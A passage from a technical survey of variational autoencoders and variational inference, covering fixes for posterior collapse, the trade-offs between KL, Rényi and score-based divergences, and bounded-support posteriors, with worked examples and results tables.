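KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues proposed in 2015, raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 during training, so the encoder can learn informative codes before the KL term pushes them toward the prior. The final objective is still the ordinary ELBO. If collapse is the best solution to that objective, as it can be when the decoder can model the data without the codes, annealing can only delay it.

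In *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) tried many annealing schedules with autoregressive decoders on CIFAR-10. Each time, the KL collapsed as its weight approached 1.

Free bits, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the objective permanently. It replaces the KL of each dimension with $\max(\lambda, \mathrm{KL}_j)$, so reducing a dimension's KL below $\lambda$ nats does not improve the objective. Below that level, only the reconstruction term acts on the encoder, and the code can carry a little information without increasing the KL penalty. However, the kink at $\lambda$ makes optimization harder, and Razavi and colleagues found the method sensitive to its settings.

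Their own method, the δ-VAE, leaves the ELBO alone and restricts the distributions instead. It chooses a family for $q$ and a prior such that the KL between them can never be less than some $\delta$. The simplest example is a standard normal prior and a $q$ whose standard deviation is fixed at 0.5. The KL in each dimension is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + 0.25 - 1 - \log 0.25\right) = 0.32 + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2,$$

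which cannot fall below 0.32 nats. But the KL reaches this minimum when the mean is zero for every input, as in the uninformative dimension with the same KL in the earlier table of collapse measures.

The floor does reduce how much the KL rises when a dimension carries information. If the means have a variance of 0.75, the dimension can carry 0.69 nats, and the average KL rises only 0.375 nats above the floor. In an ordinary VAE, carrying 0.69 nats raises the KL by at least 0.69 nats.

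The collapse threshold shows the same discount. In the earlier calculation, the encoder's mean changed to $b\,x/\sqrt{\lambda}$ and the decoder added $az$ to its output, where $\lambda$ was the variance of the data. With $\sigma$ fixed and $\beta = 1$, the objective changes by approximately

$$\frac{ab\sqrt{\lambda}}{\eta^2} - \frac{a^2\sigma^2}{2\eta^2} - \frac{b^2}{2},$$

and the best $a$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2\big(\lambda/(\sigma^2\eta^2) - 1\big)$. An informative code therefore pays off once $\lambda$ exceeds $\sigma^2\eta^2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ this is a quarter of the decoder noise, where an ordinary VAE needs the whole of it. Below that level the means stay at zero.

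Razavi and colleagues mostly used a version for sequences. Its prior correlates each latent variable with the previous one by a factor $\alpha$, while $q$ treats them as independent. For $n$ steps the floor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(n-2)\log(1+\alpha^2) - \log(1-\alpha^2)\big].$$

With two steps and $\alpha = 0.9$, this is 0.83 nats, the same as the reverse KL in the two-room example, because both cases fit an independent Gaussian to a correlated one. With 32 steps, one for each row of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 9.7 nats. The minimum again occurs when every mean is zero.

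In their experiments the codes were informative anyway. Without a floor, the KL dropped to almost nothing within a few thousand training steps. With a floor, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 2.83 bits per dimension, the same as the decoder without latent variables, and its code used about 30 bits per image. In a separate comparison, a linear classifier reached 68% accuracy on the codes of the model with the highest KL, 92 bits per image. The encoder's design probably helped, because it received only the current and later pixels, so its codes contained information that the decoder could not yet get from context.

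The built-in mismatch hurt generation because random draws from the prior did not resemble the codes the decoder was trained on. Razavi and colleagues dealt with this by training a second prior on those codes.

### Making the means differ between inputs

A floor on the KL doesn't require different inputs to have different posteriors. In *Regularizing Variational Autoencoder with Diversity and Uncertainty Awareness*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2021) make this objection and propose DU-VAE, which acts on the posterior means and variances separately.

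The method applies batch normalization to the encoder's means. In each dimension, it subtracts their batch average, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor. After each update, it rescales these factors so that the average of their squares over all dimensions equals a chosen constant $\gamma^2$. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the entropy weight above.) The means therefore cannot all stay at zero, whereas they could in the δ-VAE.

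The method applies dropout to the variances. With probability $1-p$, it replaces a variance with a minimum of 0.0585, the variance at which a Gaussian's entropy is zero. Otherwise it enlarges the variance to keep the average the same. Because entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, the average entropy falls. If the encoder outputs a variance of 1 and $p = 0.8$, the sampled variance is 0.0585 one time in five and 1.24 the rest of the time. Even with a mean of zero, this dimension has an average KL of 0.20 nats.

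Shen and colleagues compared the methods on Yelp reviews, using a recurrent decoder and 32 latent dimensions. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on 100 labelled examples to predict a review's sentiment from the encoder's means. BN-VAE is an earlier method that uses only the batch normalization, with a fixed scale.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood (nats) | KL (nats) | Estimated information (nats) | Accuracy |
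|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with annealing | 357.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.1% |
| Free bits | 357.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 75.2% |
| δ-VAE | 357.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 60.1% |
| BN-VAE | 355.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 84.5% |
| DU-VAE | 355.5 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 88.9% |

The δ-VAE's KL had a floor of 0.1 nats per dimension, or 3.2 nats in total. The KL was exactly at this floor and the codes carried no measurable information, which is the failure the formula allows. The same happened on a set of Yahoo texts. On Omniglot, the KL was again at the floor, but the estimated information was 2.4 nats.

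The VAE with annealing collapsed completely, yet its means still predicted sentiment better than the δ-VAE's. This agrees with Clapham and colleagues' finding that the means of collapsed dimensions can contain information that the sampled codes lose.

Batch normalization guarantees that the means vary, but not that they vary usefully, because it would enlarge a tiny, irrelevant difference between two inputs as readily as an important one. The classification results suggest that this was not a serious problem for text, but they are less clear for images. With five labelled examples of each Omniglot character, BN-VAE reached 31.2% accuracy, compared with 29.5% for the ordinary VAE and 40.5% for DU-VAE.

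### Sampling with less noise than the KL assumes

Demisse's λ-VAE (2026) also adjusts each dimension separately, but it changes the sampling step. It samples the code as $z = \mu + \sigma^\lambda \epsilon$ with $\lambda \ge 1$, while the objective still computes the KL for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the decoder receives noise with standard deviation 0.25, but the objective computes the KL for a posterior twice as wide.

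The change also multiplies the reconstruction gradient with respect to $\sigma$ by $\lambda\sigma^{\lambda-1}$. With $\lambda = 2$, this factor is 1.8 at $\sigma = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $\sigma = 0.1$, so the gradient grows for a dimension near collapse and shrinks for one that is already narrow. Demisse argues that this draws all dimensions towards a similar width. In an ordinary VAE on MNIST, the dimensions instead split into a narrow group and a group with $\sigma$ near 1.

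To choose $\lambda$, Demisse weighs the gain in information, $(\lambda-1)|\log\sigma|$, against $\delta$ times the increase in the true KL, where $\delta$ is a setting slightly above 1. (It is unrelated to the floor in a δ-VAE.) Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\sigma^{2\lambda} = 1 - \frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\log(1 - 1/\delta)}{2\log\sigma}.$$

If this $\lambda$ is less than 1, the rule uses 1 instead. The left-hand side of the first equation is the variance of the sampling noise, so the rule effectively caps the noise at the same level in every dimension. The cap on the standard deviation is 0.40 at $\delta = 1.19$, 0.10 at $\delta = 1.01$ and 0.03 at $\delta = 1.001$. During training, the program updates $\lambda$ every few passes through the data, using a running average of $\sigma$.

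The table gives Demisse's results. The information column comes from the channel formula, and the loss is the reported negative ELBO.

| Data | Model | Active dimensions | Information (nats) | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 14 of 30 | 23.2 | 97.2 nats |
| MNIST | λ-VAE, δ = 1.19 | 21 of 30 | 29.5 | 93.8 nats |
| MNIST | λ-VAE, δ = 1.01 | 29 of 30 | 69.4 | 78.4 nats |
| Omniglot | VAE | 17 of 30 | 25.6 | 123.1 nats |
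| Omniglot | λ-VAE, δ = 1.19 | 29 of 30 | 32.4 | 111.1 nats |
| Omniglot | λ-VAE, δ = 1.01 | 30 of 30 | 67.7 | 103.0 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 339 of 512 | 628 | 4.645 bits per dimension |
| CIFAR-10 | λ-VAE, δ = 1.001 | 512 of 512 | 1,760 | 4.314 bits per dimension |

Less noise made the codes much more informative, but it also produced the worse random draws already described for Omniglot. Demisse used an ELBO, where higher is better, to score 256 images from such draws for each model. The score was −1,776 at $\delta = 1.19$, the best of all the models compared, and −2,167 at $\delta = 1.01$.

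### Whether the λ-VAE models the data better

The reported losses suggest that the λ-VAE is also a better model of the data. That conclusion depends on which KL they contain. The negative ELBO is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood only if its KL belongs to the distribution that supplies the codes. The training objective uses the KL of a wider Gaussian, which is smaller. Writing $s = 1 - 1/\delta$ for the sampling variance, the amount it leaves out in each dimension is

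$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s - \sigma^2 + \log\frac{\sigma^2}{s}\right).$$

Demisse reports that $\sigma$ settles around 0.4 on MNIST. With $\delta = 1.01$, the sampling variance is 0.0099 and the omitted KL is 1.3 nats per dimension, or about 39 nats over 30 dimensions, while the reported improvement is only 19 nats. If the losses include the smaller KL, the corrected loss for the λ-VAE is about 118 nats, which is 21 nats worse than the ordinary VAE.

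The details for MNIST are not fully consistent, because Demisse also gives an average $\lambda$ of 5.3, whereas the rule gives 2.5 when $\sigma = 0.4$. If 5.3 is correct, the omission is larger, at 3.9 nats per dimension for $\sigma = 0.4$ or 1.7 for $\sigma = 0.65$, the value at which the rule gives 5.3. On Omniglot the average $\lambda$ is 2.5, which fits a $\sigma$ of 0.4. The omission there is again about 39 nats, and the reported improvement is 20.

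Demisse describes the losses as the ELBO on the test set but does not specify which KL they include. Judging from the other numbers, it is probably the smaller one. The true KL is at least as large as the information in the channel formula, which is 69.4 nats for MNIST at $\delta = 1.01$, given thirty dimensions with a sampling variance of 0.0099 and means of variance 1. If the reported loss of 78.4 nats included the true KL, at most 9 nats would remain for reconstructing all 784 pixels. The corresponding limit for the ordinary VAE is 74 nats. A drop from 74 to 9 is hard to believe, especially since the data set turns grey pixels black or white at random and much of the result is unpredictable.

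Demisse's reason for not using importance-weighted estimates, which average over many samples from $q$, supports the same conclusion. Demisse says they would overstate the λ-VAE's loss when the sampling noise is very small. On average, these estimates are at least as tight as the ELBO for the same sampling distribution, so if they are too pessimistic, an ELBO with the true KL would be at least as pessimistic.

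Only a rough check is possible on CIFAR-10 because $\sigma$ varies a lot between dimensions. A dimension with the average $\lambda$ of 3.14 has a $\sigma$ of 0.33 and leaves out 2.3 nats, which would come to about 1,180 nats over 512 dimensions. The reported improvement of 0.33 bits per dimension is about 705 nats per image.

None of this affects the active dimensions or the information, which don't depend on the KL in the objective. The λ-VAE is therefore a credible way to get more informative codes, but the published figures don't establish that it improves the likelihood. Evaluating it with the KL of the sampling distribution would show whether it does, without retraining.

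### Entropy from an ensemble of encoders

A more radical option is to remove the KL term. In *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization*, Aliahmadi, Babayan and van Anders (2026) train with the reconstruction loss $L$ alone and get their entropy from many encoders instead of one. With the decoder fixed, they sample encoder weights $\phi$ with probability proportional to $e^{-L(\phi)/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. They then update the decoder with the average gradient over these encoders, and repeat. Each encoder maps an image to a single point, and the spread of these points across encoders replaces $q(z|x)$.

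The decoder's updates reduce a quantity physicists call free energy, which is low when a large volume of encoder weights gives a small reconstruction error. The entropy term therefore favors decoders that work with many different encoders. The temperature sets the weight on entropy, much as $\beta$ does in a VAE. On photographs of celebrities, a high temperature produced a generic face and a lower one produced distinct individuals.

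On MNIST, all 64 dimensions of this entropic autoencoder were active, compared with 16 for a VAE and 53 for an autoencoder with no noise. It also had the highest reconstruction error, at 0.026 per pixel, compared with 0.016 for the VAE and 0.010 for the noiseless autoencoder. On a set of small face images, all 64 dimensions were again active, and the error was slightly higher than that of the VAE, which had only 3 active dimensions.

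The count of active dimensions is weak evidence here, since no prior fixes the scale of the codes. Minimizing the free energy can even favor larger codes that carry no more information. Suppose the last layer of the encoder is linear with $n$ weights, and the decoder divides its input by $c > 1$. Encoders whose last-layer weights are $c$ times larger then give the same errors as before, but they fill a volume of weight space $c^n$ times as large, so the free energy falls. An entropy bonus without a prior similarly favors larger codes in a VAE.

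The distributions of codes for different digits are better evidence. In the dimensions that Aliahmadi and colleagues plotted, these distributions were clearly distinct in the entropic autoencoder but overlapped almost completely in the VAE. Changing the scale could not produce that difference. But the spread of an image's codes reflects differences among the encoders' outputs, and the method does not tie that spread to the width of an exact posterior.

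## Choosing a divergence between narrow and wide solutions

Extra weight on entropy widens a posterior even if its width was already correct, as in the thermometer example. Switching to another divergence would not change that width, because every divergence is smallest when $q$ equals the exact posterior. The choice of divergence matters only when the family of $q$ doesn't contain the exact posterior.

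### A dial between the two KL divergences

The Rényi or α-divergences run from the reverse KL to the forward KL. Margossian and colleagues write them as

$$R_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(z|x)}{q(z)}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right], \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The divergence tends to the reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and to the forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Rényi's definition includes a logarithm, which does not change the best $q$.

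The average is over $q$, which is easy to sample, but the exact posterior still contains the unknown evidence. Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, avoid the evidence by maximizing a bound that generalizes the ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The objective's gradient averages the same per-sample gradients as the ELBO's, but weights each sample in proportion to $(p(x,z)/q(z))^\alpha$. If $p/q$ is 16 times larger for one sample than for another, the two split their combined weight equally at $\alpha = 0$, 80% to 20% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 94% to 6% at $\alpha = 1$. Samples from regions where $q$ has too little density therefore get more weight, and $q$ spreads towards those regions.

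Samples with these weights represent a blend of the two distributions, with density proportional to $p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha}$. The best Gaussian $q$ has the same means and variances as this blend. Near $\alpha = 1$ the blend is almost the exact posterior, so $q$ gets nearly the correct variances. At exactly 1, the bound equals $\log p(x)$ for every $q$ whose support covers the posterior, so it can't be used to choose between them.

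Li and Turner's $\alpha$ scale runs in the opposite direction, with the reverse KL at 1. *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) uses the same convention when applying these divergences to regressions with many candidate predictors. All values of $\alpha$ below follow the formula of Margossian and colleagues.

### The order of the solutions

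Margossian and colleagues also study score-based divergences, which compare the gradients of $\log q$ and $\log p$ instead of the densities. The evidence is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient. The reverse version averages the squared difference between the gradients over $q$ and scales it by the covariance of $q$. The forward version averages over $p$ and scales by the covariance of $p$.

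Their ordering theorem applies to a mean-field Gaussian $q$ fitted to a correlated Gaussian target. With each step along this sequence of divergences, no fitted variance decreases and at least one increases: reverse score-based, reverse KL, Rényi with rising $\alpha$, forward KL, forward score-based.

For the two rooms with correlation $\rho = 0.9$, the condition on the blend reduces to a quadratic equation for the fitted variance $s$:

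$$\alpha s^2 + (1-2\alpha)s = (1-\alpha)(1-\rho^2).$$

The table gives its solutions and those for the score-based divergences. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% interval for a room's temperature contains the true value.

| Divergence | Variance of each temperature | Entropy error (nats) | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.10 | −1.42 | 41% |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | −0.83 | 53% |
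| Rényi, α = 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.54 | 59% |
| Rényi, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 72% |
| Rényi, α = 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.54 | 85% |
| Forward KL | 1 | +0.83 | 90% |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | +1.42 | 97% |

The reverse score-based divergence is even more overconfident than the reverse KL, although its gradients are convenient to compute. In *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference*, Chen, Nott and Tan (2025) prove that the Fisher divergence, which omits the covariance scaling, is also more overconfident than the reverse KL. It gives a variance of 0.14 for the two rooms.

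### Zero and infinite variances

With three or more variables, the score-based divergences can fail completely. Suppose a hallway's temperature has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two bedrooms, the bedrooms have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and every exact variance is 1. The reverse KL gives the hallway a variance of 0.09, while the reverse score-based divergence gives it 0 and the forward version makes it infinite. Margossian and colleagues call this failure variational collapse, which is unrelated to posterior collapse.

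The KL divergences avoid these extremes because they contain the logarithm of each fitted variance. The reverse KL includes $-\log s_i$, which becomes infinite as $s_i$ approaches 0, and the forward KL includes $+\log s_i$, which becomes infinite as $s_i$ grows. Once the means match, the reverse score-based divergence is

$$n - 2\sum_i \Lambda_{ii}s_i + \sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}^2 s_i s_j,$$

which has no logarithm. A variance of zero has a finite cost, because the squared gradient of $\log q$ averages $1/s_i$ and the scaling multiplies it by $s_i$. For the hallway, the terms that pair it with the bedrooms rise faster with its variance than the linear term falls, so the minimum is at zero. The forward version has the same form with variances and precisions exchanged, and its minimum gives the hallway a precision of zero. The Fisher divergence doesn't collapse in this way, because without the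 scaling the cost of a narrow $q$ does grow as $1/s_i$. However, its solution depends on the units of the variables.

### Matching the entropy

The ordering theorem implies that exactly one $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a mean-field $q$ the same entropy as a correlated Gaussian target. The entropy of $q$ rises continuously from too low under the reverse KL to too high under the forward KL.

For two variables, the matching value is always 0.5. The quadratic equation then reduces to $s^2 = 1-\rho^2$, which is the condition for equal entropy. With more variables, the matching value depends on the exact covariance. For ten equally correlated variables, it is about 0.65 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.74 at a correlation of 0.9.

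A user who doesn't know the posterior's covariance therefore can't choose the matching $\alpha$ in advance. With ten variables and a correlation of 0.9, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ underestimates the entropy by 1.17 nats, only a modest improvement on the reverse KL's 1.73 nats. Margossian and colleagues describe finding a practical divergence for entropy estimation as an open problem.

### Targets that are not Gaussian

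Margossian and colleagues checked the ordering by fitting mean-field Gaussians to six targets. For the forward KL, they took the means and variances from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, and these determine the best $q$.

| Target | Variables | Variances in the predicted order | Entropies in the predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated Gaussian | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Crescent-shaped distribution | 2 | Yes | Yes |
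| Eight schools | 10 | No | Yes |
| Credit scoring | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Household radon levels | 91 | No | Yes |
| Stochastic volatility | 103 | No | Yes |

The order of the entropies is thus more reliable than the order of the individual variances. But the exact entropies of the non-Gaussian targets were unavailable, so the entropies show only which solution is wider, not which is correct. The evidence for intermediate values of $\alpha$ is also limited, because Margossian and colleagues ran $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ only on low-dimensional targets, where the optimization was stable. They also had no reliable way to minimize the forward score-based divergence.

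Chen and colleagues show that skewness can reverse the order even with a single variable. They fitted Gaussians to skewed versions of a normal distribution. For the most skewed one, the fitted variance was 35% of the correct value with the reverse KL, 64% with the Fisher divergence and 0.8% with the reverse score-based divergence. Despite its larger variance, the Fisher solution overlapped with only 30% of the target's density, compared with 68% for the reverse KL, and its centre was almost three standard deviations from the target's peak.

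### Importance weights in many dimensions

Because the samples come from $q$, adjusting the divergence to get a narrower or wider solution works only if some of them fall where the exact posterior has most of its probability. In high dimensions, such samples can be extremely rare, even if $q$ has the correct variance for every variable.

In the earlier case of 64 variables with correlations of 0.9, the forward KL solution has a variance of 1 in every direction, but the exact variance is only 0.1 in 63 directions. The forward KL is 70.5 nats, so the ratio $p/q$ is around $e^{70}$ for a typical draw from the exact posterior. The ratio averages 1 over draws from $q$, so at most one in $e^{70}$ of those draws can have a ratio that large, and the gradient depends on draws that will never occur during optimization.

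In *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, Geffner and Domke (2020) show that the problem appears even when the target has no correlations. They measure the quality of a gradient estimate by its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length. If the variables are independent under both $p$ and $q$, then with the reverse KL this ratio doesn't depend on the number of variables. For any other $\alpha$, each additional variable multiplies the ratio by a factor below 1, unless $q$ already matches $p$ in that variable.

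In one experiment, the target was a standard Gaussian, and $q$ started with a standard deviation of 2 in every dimension. At $\alpha = 0.4$, each extra dimension initially multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.84, so with 128 dimensions, the other 127 together multiply it by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Geffner and Domke found that the reverse KL converged in about 30 steps regardless of dimension. With 128 dimensions, the other values of $\alpha$ barely made progress in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples per step.

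Li and Turner's method normalizes the weights to sum to 1, which makes training more stable but introduces a bias. With a single sample, the weight is always 1, so the method maximizes the ELBO whatever $\alpha$ is. More samples bring it closer to the intended bound. Geffner and Domke report that in high dimensions such biased methods often minimize the reverse KL, so a user who sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 may still get the narrow solution.

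### Reverse KL with a richer family

Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, recommend using the reverse KL with a more flexible $q$ for posteriors of moderate to high dimension. The reverse KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio $p/q$, so a few very large ratios affect it much less than they affect the forward KL.

The divergences were compared on a public collection of Bayesian models. The reverse KL used 10 samples per step, while the forward KL used 200 and started from the reverse KL solution. The table gives log predictive scores on held-out data for a mean-field Gaussian, where higher is better.

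| Data set | Parameters | Markov chain Monte Carlo | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 5 | −71.1 | −71.2 | −110 |
| arK | 7 | −32.4 | −34.3 | −35.2 |
| mesquite | 8 | −1,681 | −2,512 | −∞ |
| nes1996 | 11 | −412.9 | −412.8 | −2,140.5 |
| diamonds | 26 | 22.1 | −2.6 | −3,196.6 |
| radon | 90 | −234.4 | −353.0 | −377.4 |

Failed optimization, rather than the forward KL itself, may cause some of these gaps. But even a perfect forward KL solution could predict badly, because matching the variances but not the correlations makes $q$ too wide in the directions that the data determine well. Dhaka and colleagues still consider the forward KL better for low-dimensional posteriors, based on the tails of the importance weights. The predictive scores don't show that advantage, even for the five-parameter model.

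They suggest a normalizing flow as the default, fitted with the reverse KL and then corrected by importance sampling. A normalizing flow passes a simple distribution through a series of invertible transformations. The flows were hard to optimize too, and their importance weights often remained unreliable on the larger models. The tests did not include neural networks.

*Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) still describes direct optimization of the forward KL as computationally challenging and potentially unstable. It uses a bound that averages several importance weights before taking the logarithm, which is the finite-sample version of Li and Turner's bound at $\alpha = 1$. *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026) lists two other methods that generate approximate posterior samples, Markovian score climbing, which uses Markov chains, and SMC-Wake, which uses sequential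 Monte Carlo.

A richer family can also need a covering divergence. In *Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas*, Griesbauer, Rønneberg and colleagues (2026) first fit a distribution for each variable, then freeze these and add the dependence between variables in layers. They prove that, for a correlated Gaussian target, this procedure gives the wrong variances and correlations with the reverse KL and the right ones with the forward KL. In the two-room example, the reverse KL would freeze the variances at 0.19 and then fit a correlation of 0.59 instead of 0.9. As a practical substitute for the forward KL, they use $\alpha = 0.9$, which would give a variance of 0.91 in the first step.

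In a regression with four coefficients and strongly correlated predictors, their method recovered both the variances and the correlations, while the mean-field fit was too narrow. Dhaka and colleagues would also expect a covering divergence to work on a problem this small. On a larger regression data set, the method's predictive density scores fell between those of a mean-field Gaussian and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. This comparison changed both the variational family and the divergence, so it can't show how much the divergence contributed.

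### Training on simulated pairs

The forward KL is easy to minimize if the model is fixed and can generate data. Averaged over observations from the model, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x))\big] = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}\big[\log q(z|x)\big].$$

A program draws $z$ from the prior, simulates an observation $x$ from the likelihood, and trains $q$ to give the known $z$ a high density. This training doesn't require importance weights or the value of $p(x|z)$.

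For the thermometer, this means simulating many temperatures and readings, then regressing temperature on reading. The slope is 0.75 and the residual variance is 0.25, which gives the exact posterior for every reading.

This training covers the observations that the model tends to produce, so $q$ can be badly wrong for real data that look different. It also suits VAEs poorly, because their decoders initially generate images unlike the real ones. Although the ideal solution has the correct variances, a network trained on a limited number of pairs can be overconfident.

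### Covering divergences that find only one peak

An intermediate value of $\alpha$ may still select a single peak, even though researchers often call every $\alpha$ above 0 "mass-covering". In the earlier example of a mixture with peaks at −10 and 10, the wide Gaussian that matches the whole mixture has a smaller α-divergence than the Gaussian that matches the right-hand peak only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.69, so the single-peak solution is still better at $\alpha = 0.5$.

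Even at a higher $\alpha$, an optimizer that starts on the right-hand peak may stay there. The other peak is 20 standard deviations away, so no draw from $q$ will reach it. At every draw, $p/q$ is almost exactly 1/2, so the normalized weights are almost equal and can't be used to detect that $q$ misses half of the probability.

The tails of $q$ also affect where the forward KL places it. Stephenson and Broderick (2016), in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, study the forward KL for a target with two identical peaks and a symmetric $q$ of fixed shape. They prove that centring $q$ between the peaks is at least as good as centring it on one of them if $\log q$ is concave, and that the reverse holds if $\log q$ is convex.

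The forward KL is lowest when $\log q$, averaged over the target, is highest. For a target with two narrow peaks 20 units apart, a Gaussian with variance 1 centred midway has a log density 50 nats below its maximum at both peaks. If it is centred on one peak, its log density is at its maximum there but 200 nats below it at the other, an average of 100, so the midpoint is better. A Cauchy distribution with scale 1 has much heavier tails. Its log density is 4.6 nats below its maximum at both peaks when centred midway, but only 3.0 nats below on average when centred on one peak, so one peak is better. If $q$ can also change its width, the midpoint may be better again.

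Stephenson and Broderick observed both outcomes with expectation propagation, an algorithm that approximates forward KL minimization by improving one factor of $q$ at a time. They generated 100 points from two Gaussian clusters and inferred the clusters' means, using a $q$ with Student's t tails. The algorithm converged to one of the posterior's two peaks when the true means were 2 and 5, but placed $q$ between the peaks when the means were 2 and 2.25. The theorem explains these results only heuristically, because a t distribution is log-concave near its centre but log-convex further out, and the algorithm doesn't exactly minimize the forward KL.

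Finding one peak was arguably the better result here. The two peaks differed only in how the clusters were labeled, so either one described the data fully. A Gaussian stretched across both would have put much of its probability on cluster means that fit the data poorly.

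## Changing the posterior's support and shape

Changing the divergence can widen or narrow a Gaussian posterior, but a different support or heavier tails require another family of distributions. Switching families usually changes the width too, so an improvement may come from the new width or from the new support or tails.

### Which supports keep the divergence finite

The reverse KL is infinite if $q$ extends beyond the support of the other distribution, and the forward KL is infinite if $q$ fails to cover that support. The ELBO contains the reverse KL from $q$ to the prior, which is infinite for a Gaussian posterior and a uniform prior on $[-1, 1]$. A posterior that covers only a small part of the prior's support doesn't cause this problem. Training on simulated pairs minimizes the forward KL, so a single simulated $z$ outside the support of $q$ makes the loss infinite.

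An approximation with bounded support can have a small reverse KL to the exact posterior. In the thermometer example, the exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The table compares it with the best uniform approximation and the best Epanechnikov approximation, whose density is a parabola that falls to zero at both ends.

| Posterior | Support | Variance | Entropy (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL |
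|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (exact) | All real numbers | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Epanechnikov | −0.12 to 2.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.05 | Infinite |
| Uniform | 0.13 to 1.87 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.18 | Infinite |

All three have the target's variance. When the target is Gaussian and $q$ can change only its centre and scale, the reverse KL is always lowest at that variance, and the remaining KL is the difference in entropy between the target and $q$. Even over 64 independent dimensions, the Epanechnikov shape would add only about 3 nats to the KL.

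### A decoder that makes no random choices

For some decoders, the small overlap between Gaussian tails makes the loss infinite. *Deterministic Decoding for Discrete Data in Variational Autoencoders* (Polykovskiy and Vetrov, 2020) studies models of discrete sequences, such as the strings of characters that describe molecules. The decoder always picks the highest-scoring character, so each code $z$ produces exactly one string. The log-likelihood is 0 if that string is correct and minus infinity if it is not.

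Suppose two strings have Gaussian posteriors with means −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the decoder switches from one string to the other at $z = 0$, about three samples in ten million land on the wrong side. The average loss is still infinite, and moving the boundary or narrowing the posteriors doesn't make it finite. Two uniform posteriors with a half-width of 0.4 never overlap, so the decoder can always be right and the loss is just the KL to the prior.

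Minimizing the KL then widens the posteriors until they touch. With a uniform prior on $[-1, 1]$, a uniform posterior of half-width $\sigma$ has a KL of $-\log\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is also the prior probability of its interval. The intervals share a total probability of 1, so the average KL is lowest when each string's interval has a prior probability equal to the string's frequency. The loss then equals the entropy of the data, which is the lowest loss any model can achieve. Each $q$ also equals the exact posterior, because only codes in a string's interval produce that string.

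Polykovskiy and Vetrov observed this process on strings of six bits, where each bit was 1 with probability 0.8. The uniform posteriors first kept a small margin between them, then grew until they covered the two-dimensional latent space like bricks. To keep each posterior inside the prior's support, they pass its two endpoints through tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

An optimizer can't start from an infinite loss, so training uses a smooth approximation with a temperature $\tau$. A character that doesn't have the highest score contributes a factor of at most $\tau$, so every wrong string adds at least $\log(1/\tau)$ nats to the loss. If the total loss stays below some constant $C$, the error rate can't exceed $C/\log(1/\tau)$. This bound falls slowly as $\tau$ decreases, and lowering $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves it.

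The approximation also makes the loss finite for Gaussian posteriors, so Polykovskiy and Vetrov could compare the two shapes with the same decoder. The bounded posterior has a density proportional to $(1-u^2)^3$, where $u$ is the distance from the centre divided by the half-width. They trained models on about two million molecules, raised the KL weight step by step, and recorded results at equal reconstruction accuracy. The table gives the distance between generated and real molecules in the features of a chemistry network, where lower is better.

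| Decoder | Posterior | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian | 0.205 | 0.344 | 0.772 |
| Random | Bounded | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.753 |
| Deterministic | Gaussian | 0.198 | 0.312 | 0.711 |
| Deterministic | Bounded | 0.194 | 0.311 | 0.690 |

At 90% reconstruction accuracy, the deterministic decoder lowers the distance by 0.061 with Gaussian posteriors. Switching to the bounded posterior lowers it by another 0.021, about as much as the results vary between runs. This second comparison nearly isolates the effect of support because the decoder and reconstruction accuracy stay fixed, although the posteriors' variances may still differ.

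On another set of molecules, the bounded posteriors lowered the share of random draws that were valid molecules from 78.3% to 73.5% with the random decoder and from 63.1% to 61.4% with the deterministic one. Polykovskiy and Vetrov suggest that some regions of latent space lie outside every posterior, so the decoder never trains there.

### The Epanechnikov posterior

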